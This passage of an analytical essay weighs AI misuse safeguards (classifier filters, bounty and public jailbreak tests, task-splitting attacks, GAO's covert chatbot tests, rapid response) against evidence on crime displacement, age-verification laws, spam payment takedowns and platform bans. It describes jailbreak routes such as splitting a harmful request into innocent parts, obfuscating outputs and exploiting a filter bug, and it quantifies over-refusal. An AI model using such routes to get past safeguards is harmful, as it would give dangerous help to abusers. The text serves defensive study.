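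The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues reason that one answer would be of little use to an amateur trying to make a chemical weapon, who would need detailed answers to many questions and could not tell whether those answers were correct.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 actively took part. It told them how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. Anthropic estimated from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, none of which showed answers to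 all ten questions, though nine showed answers to more than six.

In many of the best reports, participants had exploited the scoring more than the filters. Some reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless. Others obtained answers so long that they matched enough items on the grader's checklist. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens (words or fragments of words) after the filter had flagged an answer. A developer who considers only how people might trick a filter could easily miss a fault in the software around it.

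The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, 86% of the attacks succeeded against a version of Claude without the filters and 4.4% against one with them. The filters added 23.7% to the computing cost.

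In February 2025 Anthropic put a chatbot with safeguards online for a week and invited the public to break them. The 339 participants made more than 300,000 attempts over about 3,700 hours. Nobody got past the safeguards on all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day test would have looked like a complete success. Four people then got through all eight in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline universal.

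### The routes that remained

Anthropic's researchers continued to attack the two-filter design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, and finding one took 27 hours on average. The bounty programme had searched for longer without finding a universal jailbreak, but it tested far stricter filters.

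Two broad classes of attack remained. Reconstruction attacks spread a harmful request over separate parts of a longer text. Output obfuscation disguises the answer, sometimes so well that it looks innocent to anyone who has not seen the request. The original filters judged the request and the answer separately, without using either as context for the other. Anthropic had foreseen the general idea of coded communication and had trained the first filter to block attempts to set it up, but this did not block every version.

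Disguising an exchange to get past the filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of these attacks on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right normally, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A person who gets past the filter this way may therefore receive bad instructions. But the difference between the two attacks also suggests that an attacker could look for a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

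Anthropic's first fix was an "exchange classifier", a filter that reads each answer together with the request. It took 50% more compute to run, so the team put a filter that needed less compute in front of it and sent only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. In the final design, the first filter is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to calculations the model makes anyway. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Because the probe uses the model's internal workings, the theorem about fast external filters does not apply to it.

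| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

The saving in cost is beyond doubt, but the improvement in protection rests on small numbers. If the final design were no better than the original, 198,000 attempts should have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks. Treating the attempts as independent, the chance of finding no more than one would have been

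(1 + 3.7) × e^(−3.7) ≈ 12%

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak, which is encouraging but could be luck. The bounty programme had not found one for the earlier two-stage design either, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Some people clearly find more in an hour of searching than others do.

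### The cost of refusing harmless requests

A filter that refused everything would be perfectly secure, so figures for successful attacks mean little without figures for refusals. The practical version of the original filters, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 19 conversations that is too small to distinguish from chance. Filters that cover more kinds of harm can wrongly refuse more innocent users. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, the filters wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

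The final design flagged 0.05% of live traffic in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but they also found that the old two-filter design refused only 0.073% after they rebuilt and retuned it. Most of the apparent gain may therefore come from tuning and measurement rather than the new design.

Even a rate of 0.05% can mean many wrong refusals, because real attempts to build weapons are presumably very rare. Suppose that 100 of every 10 million exchanges are real attempts, and that a filter catches 95 of them. If it also flags 0.05% of the rest, it refuses about 5,000 harmless requests, or more than 50 for each real attempt it stops. At the prototype's rate of 44%, it would refuse about 4.4 million harmless requests.

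These refusals affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable increase in refusals for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters did. The typical user affected may be a chemistry student, and an average refusal rate will seldom show this.

Better training can sometimes reduce both unsafe responses and refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests and refused fewer harmless ones. The trade-off remains, since making any given model stricter can still cause it to refuse more requests from innocent users.

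### Misuse in harmless-looking parts

The hypothetical translation gang avoided the filter for love letters by submitting one sentence at a time. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how much splitting a task this way helps an attacker. It assumes the attacker has two models, a weak one that refuses nothing and a strong one that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers.

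The benefit to the attacker is

misuse uplift = success rate with the strong model − success rate with the weak model alone

To measure this, Brown and colleagues needed questions that were too hard for the weak model and that the strong model would refuse to answer. They had a language model write 4,800 multiple-choice questions and kept a question only if three strong models that were willing to answer it agreed on the answer, safety-trained models refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Only 50 biology questions met all three criteria.

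The table gives the percentage of these questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

Splitting the task into parts helped most with GPT-5, the model that was hardest to jailbreak by ordinary methods. It made less difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions when asked directly. A developer who trains a model to refuse openly harmful requests may therefore have blocked only the requests that look like misuse. GPT-5 still caught some of the parts, and answered only 48.3% of them.

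The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the benefit. GPT-5 scored 1.3% because it refused, whereas guessing among four options would score 25%, so the uplift over guessing is about 26 percentage points. The weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Newer open-weight models may be able to answer many of these questions without help, and the strong model adds nothing on questions that an attacker's own model can answer. Choosing the right answer from a list is also much easier than growing a pathogen.

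Brown and colleagues found that individual parts were significantly harder to recognise as misuse than ordinary jailbreaks. They propose "stateful" defences, which examine all of a user's requests over time and block the user if evidence of misuse accumulates. Such monitoring would eventually catch the Leipzig account in the earlier example. They acknowledge that an abuser may respond by switching accounts.

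### The government's test of four chatbots

The tests above all had developers' help or took place in a laboratory, but the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested four commercial chatbots in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes how investigators got attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two of the chatbots produced plans for bombings intended to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible.

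Every chatbot's safeguards reacted by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but investigators got round them with techniques that GAO calls common and had each plan in less than 12 hours. Since the safeguards reacted, the developers must have foreseen this kind of harm, and they almost certainly knew about techniques this common. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that one company locked the investigators' account only after its chatbot had given them the information.

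The companies objected that GAO had no control group, so its test can't show whether an investigator with a search engine could have produced the same plans. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but it found that the chatbots combined it within hours, work that would otherwise take weeks or months. A control group would have tested that difference. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that GAO had used a paid American account, a type of account it considers less risky and moderates differently. The companies also pointed out that they had strengthened their safeguards since May.

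The sample was also small. If investigators had the same independent chance of success with each chatbot, four successes out of four are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any chance above about 47% (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The test does not rank the companies either, because GAO set different tasks and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan.

Anthropic's research concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it didn't cover ordinary explosives or attacks on substations. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says that jailbreaks are often much easier to find for subjects other than biological misuse, even in the same model, and that some harmful requests need no jailbreak at all.

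GAO had already warned in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the companies mostly responded to the covert test by saying they were still refining their products.

### Whether it is enough to raise the cost

Defenders of safeguards can accept all of this. If a safeguard makes misuse slow, expensive or unreliable, some people will give up even though a route remains, just as a bicycle lock stops many people who don't have power tools.

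AISI's experts looked for a universal jailbreak for biological questions in two leading systems released six months apart. Finding one took ten minutes in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, about forty times as long. AISI has still found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

Each of those two times comes from a single search. In the first, the testers used a weakness that was already public, whereas in the second they had to invent a method. Part of the forty-fold difference may therefore reflect one known weakness that the first developer had not fixed. Safeguards also do not improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public contest, AISI found almost no correlation between a model's ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097), so developers have to work on protection separately.

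Seven hours would hardly discourage a determined group with an expert. An amateur would need much longer and might fail. But search time is a cost that only one person has to pay. If finding a jailbreak takes F hours, k people use it before the developer blocks it, and each use takes c hours of extra work, the average cost per person is

F/k + c

The one high-risk jailbreak for Anthropic's final design took 30 hours to find. That would average less than two minutes of searching per person if its discoverer shared it with 1,000 people, but ten hours per person if Anthropic blocked it after three people had used it. A long search time therefore protects the public more when the developer notices a leak quickly.

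In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When the search is automated, money is a more useful measure of the effort needed to find a jailbreak than expert hours.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone refused by one of the better-defended models could spend $300 to jailbreak a weaker one, so the extra protection may deter few people, as in the simple model of displacement. The protection matters more when the better-defended models are also more capable, because an abuser who switches has to accept worse help.

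AISI's version of the cost argument relies on that difference. It expects the price of building a model with any given ability to fall, so that dangerous abilities will eventually be available without safeguards. Strong safeguards on the most advanced models can delay this, and AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer". If AISI is right, safeguards can be worthwhile even though they all eventually fail, provided that governments and companies use the delay to prepare.

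The second term in the formula, c, may be more durable than the first. It includes the bad answers that disguised requests produce, and nobody can eliminate those for everyone by sharing a method. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a weapon requires many steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. For ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and that the attacker can't look up a missing step elsewhere.

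A safeguard's success rate on single requests can also understate its protection if the developer monitors accounts as well as requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who made ten independent attempts at Astra's rate would still have a 59% chance of at least one success, because 0.915¹⁰ is about 0.41. But about nine of those attempts would be refused, which is evidence against the user, and OpenAI treats accounts it considers higher-risk more strictly.

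### Blocking a new attack after a few examples

If the effort attackers spend searching for a jailbreak matters only until the developer reacts, the developer may do better to react faster than to look for a perfect filter. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied the faster approach in *Rapid Response*. In their method, a language model writes many variations on a jailbreak that somebody has already used, and the developer retrains a filter to block them all.

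After seeing one example of each jailbreak strategy, the best filter tested reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. Against unfamiliar variants of those strategies, the factor was more than 15. The developer didn't need to foresee the method of attack in either case. The filter protected less well against unfamiliar variants, just as protection for image classifiers weakened when attacks became less like those in training.

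Companies have since adopted similar methods. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it planned to generate imitations of any jailbreaks it discovered and use them to train new filters. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that repaired weaknesses have not returned, then searches for more jailbreaks with its latest automated attackers. Neither company has published figures on how long a new jailbreak typically keeps working, which are needed to judge whether the response is fast enough.

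During the 2025 public demonstration, Anthropic left its filters unchanged all week so that participants could keep working on the same target. In a live product, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered the filters, and perhaps blocked the successful methods before anyone completed all eight questions.

Rapid response works only if the developer notices the attack and still controls the model. The first few successful attacks may do harm before the developer notices them. A request split into innocent parts may never attract attention, and a jailbreak that an abuser keeps private is harder to detect. The developer also cannot update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

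### Testers and real abusers

Testing cannot show that a system has no remaining ways around its safeguards, but it can help estimate how rarely testers would find one. In 1,736 hours of testing, no one found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's final design. If each hour is treated as an independent trial, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours of similar effort. That bound applies to those testers, using their methods, on those eight questions. It does not cover the experts outside the bounty programme who broke the two-stage design, because their effort was not similar.

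Testers sometimes have advantages that abusers lack. In the public demonstration, participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Someone following instructions for a real weapon might have to try them to find out. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off some safeguards so that AISI could test the others separately. Weaknesses found with such help may be very hard to find without it.

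Abusers have other advantages. They can wait for months, buy stolen accounts, combine several companies' models and keep their discoveries secret. They also choose their own goals, whereas Anthropic's testers had to get the model to answer a fixed list of questions. In the bounty programme for the prototype, testers got an answer to the easiest question in more than 30 reports and to the hardest in only four. A different list could have made the same filters look much stronger or weaker.

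Above all, developers learn little from the tests about what real abusers want or how badly they want it. Anthropic selected its first group partly for ethical judgement and paid out $95,000 to keep them trying. A bounty hunter who is refused has a financial reason to try again. A real abuser might try again, switch to another chatbot or lose interest, and a developer can't tell from a red-teaming report how many would do each.

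## Where activity goes when crime prevention or a law closes one route

Outside AI, researchers can more easily observe what people do after a route is closed. Criminologists have counted crimes before and after prevention projects, and economists have recently tracked the browsing of people who lost access to a favourite website.

### Displacement in 102 evaluations

Situational crime prevention makes a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with better locks, without trying to change the offender's character. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of it. Many of these looked for several types of displacement, so the review covers 572 separate checks. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, gives the results.

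| Type | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Spatial checks make up almost half of the total in the last row, and they account for the similar rates that criminologists often cite as evidence that benefits spread about as often as crime moves. For the other four types together, evaluators found displacement in 84 of 300 checks (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). Rewording a blocked request to a chatbot is a change of tactics, and only 49 of the checks concerned tactics.

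These percentages measure how often crime moved, not how much of it moved. In the thirteen evaluations with enough data to compare them, spatial displacement was on average smaller than the project's reduction in crime. In an earlier review of 33 studies, John Eck found only three that reported substantial displacement.

Studies of "hot spots" policing, in which officers concentrate on the few streets or addresses with the most crime, have had similar results. In one early review, none of the five studies that looked for displacement found a substantial immediate shift of crime into surrounding areas, and four found signs of diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime fell in those areas too. By 2019 researchers had measured displacement in 40 tests of hot spots policing. The pooled results favoured a small diffusion of benefits, though results varied greatly between tests.

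Most of this research looks for displaced crime close to where the project ran. An offender who moves to another city, or takes up internet fraud, would probably go uncounted. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing accepts that the figures for displacement may therefore be too low.

### Why many offenders stop

Offenders' own accounts suggest that crime does not come from a fixed urge that always finds another outlet when one is blocked. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a study published in 1984, only 43% said they would look for another target after something prevented a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

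Moving also takes effort. An offender knows the streets and escape routes near home and work, and has to learn a new district before offending there safely. Displacement therefore becomes less likely with distance from the places an offender knows, a pattern criminologists call "familiarity decay". Drug dealers may also find that other dealers defend the next corner. After police closed streets and stepped up patrols around a prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had worked there because it was an easy way to make money, and they left the trade when it became harder.

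People with stronger motives are more likely to keep offending when one route is closed. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects more displacement from addicts, career criminals and people who offend for money than from opportunists. But when new identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, researchers found no rise in the other crimes the fraudsters might have taken up.

### Measuring how much moved

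Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, describe a measure they devised for the amount of displacement, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It uses crime counts from three areas. The treated area is where the project runs, the buffer area surrounds it and would probably receive any displaced crime, and the control area is somewhere the project should not affect. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives the formula as

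WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) / (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

where R, D and C are the numbers of crimes in the treated, buffer and control areas, and b and a stand for before and after the project.

Suppose crimes in the treated area fall from 100 to 60, crimes in the buffer area rise from 50 to 60, and the control area stays at 200. Then

WDQ = (60/200 − 50/200) / (60/200 − 100/200) = 0.05 / −0.20 = −0.25

The project prevented 40 crimes in the treated area, but 10 extra crimes occurred next door, so displacement offset a quarter of the gain and the net reduction was 30. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* explains that a positive displacement quotient indicates diffusion of benefits. A quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement offset part of the gain, and one below −1 means that displacement exceeded the gain.

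The answer depends heavily on the control area. Suppose crime there had fallen from 200 to 160 while the other counts stayed the same. On that trend, the treated area would have had 80 crimes without the project, so the project prevented only 20. The buffer area would have had 40 crimes, so its 60 include 20 extra. The quotient is then −1, which means the project prevented no crime overall.

Small counts are another problem. If crimes occur independently, two successive counts of about 50 typically differ by about 10 through chance alone, and the apparent displacement in the example is no larger than that.

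The quotient also has no useful meaning if crime in the treated area did not fall relative to the control area, because a project that prevented no crime can't have pushed any elsewhere. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, the paper that introduced the measure, requires such a fall before displacement can be attributed to a project. When Bowers and Johnson applied the quotient to a series of British burglary projects, they found that where burglary fell, the surrounding area was more likely to benefit than to suffer.

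### Hijackers and metal detectors

Terrorist groups have far stronger motives than most burglars, and they did switch to other kinds of attack. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and an early study by the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings afterwards. Enders and Sandler, in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), also studied other kinds of attack. They used quarterly counts of transnational terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how the number of each kind changed after the detectors were installed. Their statistical model allowed each kind of attack to depend on earlier attacks of every kind.

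Hijackings and attacks involving diplomats fell, but assassinations and kidnappings rose. So did barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside.

In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses that economise on scarce resources. If one kind of attack starts to require more resources, they switch to a similar kind. The US National Science Foundation reports a related conclusion by Sandler that when buildings were protected, attackers who targeted people instead may have caused fewer recorded incidents but more human suffering. Criminologists would call this malign displacement.

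The study of metal detectors does not establish that they did more harm than good. A hijacking can endanger hundreds of passengers and an assassination may have one victim, so adding the counts together doesn't measure the total harm. Other things also changed at about the same time, including an agreement in February 1973 between the United States and Cuba, a favourite destination for hijackers, to prosecute or return them.

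### Age checks on adult websites

Changing websites takes much less effort than planning a different kind of attack. Since 2023, twenty-five American states have passed laws that require pornographic websites to check that visitors are adults, for instance by asking for official identification. Pornhub, the largest such site, responded by blocking all visitors from most of these states. Its main competitors, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. A user in a blocked state could visit a competitor or use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's location by sending the connection through a computer elsewhere.

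Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google Trends, which reports how popular a search term is in each state. They compared each state that had an age-verification law with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other states chosen to resemble it before the law. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for the largest site that complied were down 51%, searches for the largest site that did not comply were up 48.1%, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%. The researchers concluded that people had adapted mainly by moving to sites without age checks, though total use had probably fallen somewhat.

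The 51% fall and the 48.1% rise are percentages of different totals, so their similarity does not show that almost everyone moved. If the first site had 1,000 searches and the second 400, the first would lose 510 and the second would gain only 192. Google Trends gives relative popularity, not the number of searches, so it would not show the difference of 318.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) measured browsing time instead, using records from about 550,000 computers and phones whose owners had agreed to let a research company, Comscore, track their browsing. The study compared devices in states where Pornhub had just shut down with devices in states where it had not, from 16 weeks before the shutdown to eight weeks after. Comscore assigns each device a location from its owner's registered details, so it still counts a Texan's device as being in Texas when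 the owner uses a VPN.

Before the shutdowns, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most popular adult sites. The table shows what happened to those minutes in the second month afterwards.

| Outcome | Minutes per week | Share of all time | Share of time on sites that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that ignored the law | 2.29 | 49% | – |
| Continued on restricted sites, mainly through VPNs | 1.41 | 30% | 59% |
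| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |

Almost half of the time was spent on sites that never restricted access, so none of it counts as displacement. Of the time spent on sites that complied, about a fifth ended and the rest continued in some form.

The two studies found similar losses for the largest site, Pornhub, where time spent fell by 54%. They disagree about whether people mainly responded by moving to other sites, as the search data indicate, or by using VPNs, as the browsing data indicate. This is partly because someone may search for a VPN once and use it for a year, but search for a website's name every week. Google also infers a user's state from their internet connection, so if a Texan's VPN runs through Colorado, their later searches count towards Colorado. Browsing records are therefore the better guide to how much activity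 continued and how.

The Comscore data have gaps too. Comscore cannot track private browsing windows, and 87% of the devices were desktop or laptop computers, although most visits to Pornhub come from phones. Brown, Davis and Pope could not observe VPN use directly, so they inferred it from the time people still spent on restricted sites, though people may have spent a little of that time reading the notice that the site was closed. Total time on all adult sites, including the less popular ones, fell by 8% (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 11%).

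The records also don't cover anyone under 18, the group the laws were meant to protect. The researchers found two pieces of indirect evidence, which conflict. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, so teenagers might also get around the block. But the fall was larger on computers in households with children than on those in households without.

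When people lost access to Pornhub, more of the time they had spent there continued through VPNs than moved to XVideos, even though VPNs take some trouble to set up and XVideos was free and a few keystrokes away. Some of the viewing stopped, whereas the easiest-route model would have predicted that almost everyone would move to XVideos. People evidently preferred the site they knew, and a small inconvenience was enough to put some of them off.

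### Cutting off a spammer's bank

The earlier obstacles all left offenders or users with plenty of alternatives. Campaigns against spam tested what happens when there are few. Most people who send spam for counterfeit pills or pirated software work on commission for a sponsor, who supplies the goods and takes the payments. The sponsor needs a website address, a computer to host the site and a bank that will accept card payments. Early campaigns tried to block the emails and shut down the websites.

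In 2011 a group of computer scientists traced test purchases and found that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods that spammers advertised. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a paper by members of the group, explains why this makes banks a good target for efforts to stop spam. A seller can replace a website address within minutes for a few dollars, but may need weeks to find a new bank. Banks also commonly hold back about 10% of a risky customer's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds, so a seller who loses an account may lose that money too, sometimes more than $1 million.

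By then, companies whose brands the sellers copied had started to use this weakness. An investigator would buy something from a seller's website, see which bank took the payment and complain to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank. In nearly every case, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days. McCoy and colleagues made their own purchases for two years and recorded what happened when they next tried to buy from a seller whose account was no longer in use.

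| Next purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers to other banks. The evidence that they drove sellers out of business is much weaker, because purchases failed almost as often when nobody had complained. But this comparison leaves out part of the effect, because it covers only accounts that had already closed, and complaints work mainly by getting accounts closed.

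After complaints, purchases also failed more often for software accounts (6 of 16, or 38%) than for pharmacy accounts (4 of 32, or 13%). Sixteen accounts are too few to be conclusive, but the sellers' own messages support the difference. In November 2011, one software sponsor told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's name for pirated software). A week later, someone reported that every such programme had closed.

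McCoy and colleagues attribute this success partly to thoroughness. One software manufacturer pursued all the sellers at once and complained about each new account they opened, so any bank that took them on could expect complaints. The campaign against pharmacies covered a smaller share of a larger, more profitable trade, and many sellers found new banks.

Sellers also tried to spot the investigators. Some pharmacies telephoned new customers, and others demanded a driving licence or a prescription before taking payment. These checks made test purchases harder but also put off real buyers. One spammer complained that only about 10% of orders now went through. By 2016, according to a talk by McCoy (2016), payment processors that worked with counterfeiters were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators and trying to let only genuine customers through.

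Payments were a better target than websites because sellers had few other ways to get money from ordinary Western customers. At one large online pharmacy, more than 95% of revenue came through card networks. Targeting payments is less useful against someone who sells nothing, such as a propagandist, or who can persuade victims to pay in cryptocurrency.

### When switching takes seconds

Unfamiliarity with the alternatives should deter offenders much less online, where a fraudster who loses access to one chatbot can paste the same request into another. The rate of displacement for AI misuse is therefore probably higher than the low rates found in studies of locks and patrols.

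The age-verification study is a closer comparison because its subjects, like chatbot users, could switch in seconds. It is some evidence that not everyone will. But the study's subjects were looking for entertainment, and a fraudster who depends on a chatbot for income has more reason to persist.

The spam campaigns suggest that AI companies should look for a step that is slow and expensive for misusers to replace. An ordinary chatbot account is easy to replace, more like a spammer's website address than a spammer's bank. Proof of identity is harder to replace if companies check it properly, but requiring it does not stop someone for whom an open-weight model is good enough.

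Measuring the result would also be harder than it was for the criminologists, who had police records for the treated, buffer and control areas. Comscore avoided a similar problem by tracking people's devices instead of websites. A panel of volunteers who let researchers record which AI services they use could show how ordinary customers react to a new restriction, though few fraudsters would join.

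## Platform bans and content removal

Social media companies also restrict what users can do by banning accounts, shutting down communities or blocking certain words. Much of what people post is public, so researchers can sometimes see where users go next. But companies don't choose whom to ban at random, so researchers have to find a fair comparison for each ban afterwards.

Many of these studies measure "toxicity", a computer program's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a post is to be rude or abusive. Researchers can use it to compare millions of posts, but the program can miss hostility expressed in unfamiliar terms.

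### Effects on the platform that imposes the ban

In 2015 Reddit, a discussion site made up of thousands of communities, banned r/fatpeoplehate, whose members mocked overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist community. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) compared people who had posted in these communities with similar users who had not. More of the banned communities' users than expected stopped using Reddit, and those who stayed reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80%. Some tried to start replacement communities but failed. The researchers identified hate speech by words typical of the two banned communities, so they could have missed new terms, and they could not see what people did after leaving Reddit.

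In June 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 communities at once. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) studied 16,828 regular contributors to 15 of the most popular ones. It compared what these people posted elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and the seven months after the ban. About 15.6% stopped posting altogether, and the rest became 6.6% less toxic on average. However, the toxicity of 5% of users rose by more than 70%. In 14 of the 15 communities, the people who left had been more toxic than those who stayed.

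About 10% of the regulars from r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing community, stopped using Reddit, compared with 24% from r/The_Donald, which supported Donald Trump, and 32% from r/GenderCritical. Cima and colleagues had no comparison group of unaffected users. Some regulars would have left within seven months anyway, and some would have become angrier during a period that included a presidential election. The study therefore can't show how many of the sharp rises in toxicity were reactions to the ban.

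Facebook has tried removing leaders instead of closing communities. On six occasions, it removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, followed 26,359 people who had seen or responded to those members' posts. Because the removals happened on different dates, they could compare audiences that had lost their leaders with audiences that had not yet lost theirs.

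Before the removals, people in these audiences saw an average of 4.9 hateful items a day. Afterwards they saw nearly half an item less, a fall of about 10%, and the number still fell when the researchers left out the leaders' own posts. At first, the leaders' most frequent viewers saw and produced more hateful content, but this reversed within two months. Thomas and Wahedi worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and had data only from Facebook. If someone followed a banned leader to the messaging service Telegram, the researchers would know only that this person now saw less hate on Facebook.

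### Communities that moved or refused to close

Some communities move to a new site together when a platform restricts or bans them. Reddit banned r/Incels, a misogynistic community for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting, and it banned that community four months later. The leaders of both communities set up their own websites and urged members to follow. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) compared each community in the 120 days before its move and the 120 days after.

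Daily posts dropped by an estimated 55% of their earlier average for The_Donald and 73% for Incels, after allowing for existing trends and leaving out 15 days on either side of the move. These figures describe the sudden drop at the time of the move, and the totals for the whole period are very different.

| Over 120 days | The_Donald, before | The_Donald, after | Incels, before | Incels, after |
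|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 358,000 | 411,000 |
| People who posted | 80,002 | 38,510 | 18,088 | 2,270 |

The archive of Reddit posts is missing some days, so the true totals before the moves were probably higher. Even so, both communities kept most of their posting volume with far fewer contributors.

This could mean that the move made people more active, or that the most active people were the ones who moved. To find out, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for identical usernames on Reddit and the new sites, and found 8,651 for The_Donald and 286 for Incels. These people had already posted much more than other members on Reddit. After moving, those from The_Donald posted about 43% less on average, and those from Incels 31% less. Posts per person therefore rose because the more active members were the ones who moved.

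By contrast, the share of posts that were toxic rose by about 32% among the matched members of The_Donald. The departure of milder members can't explain the rise, since the researchers compared the same people. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that their views had hardened either, because they could now write things that Reddit's moderators would have removed. The 10% rise among matched members of Incels was small enough to be due to chance.

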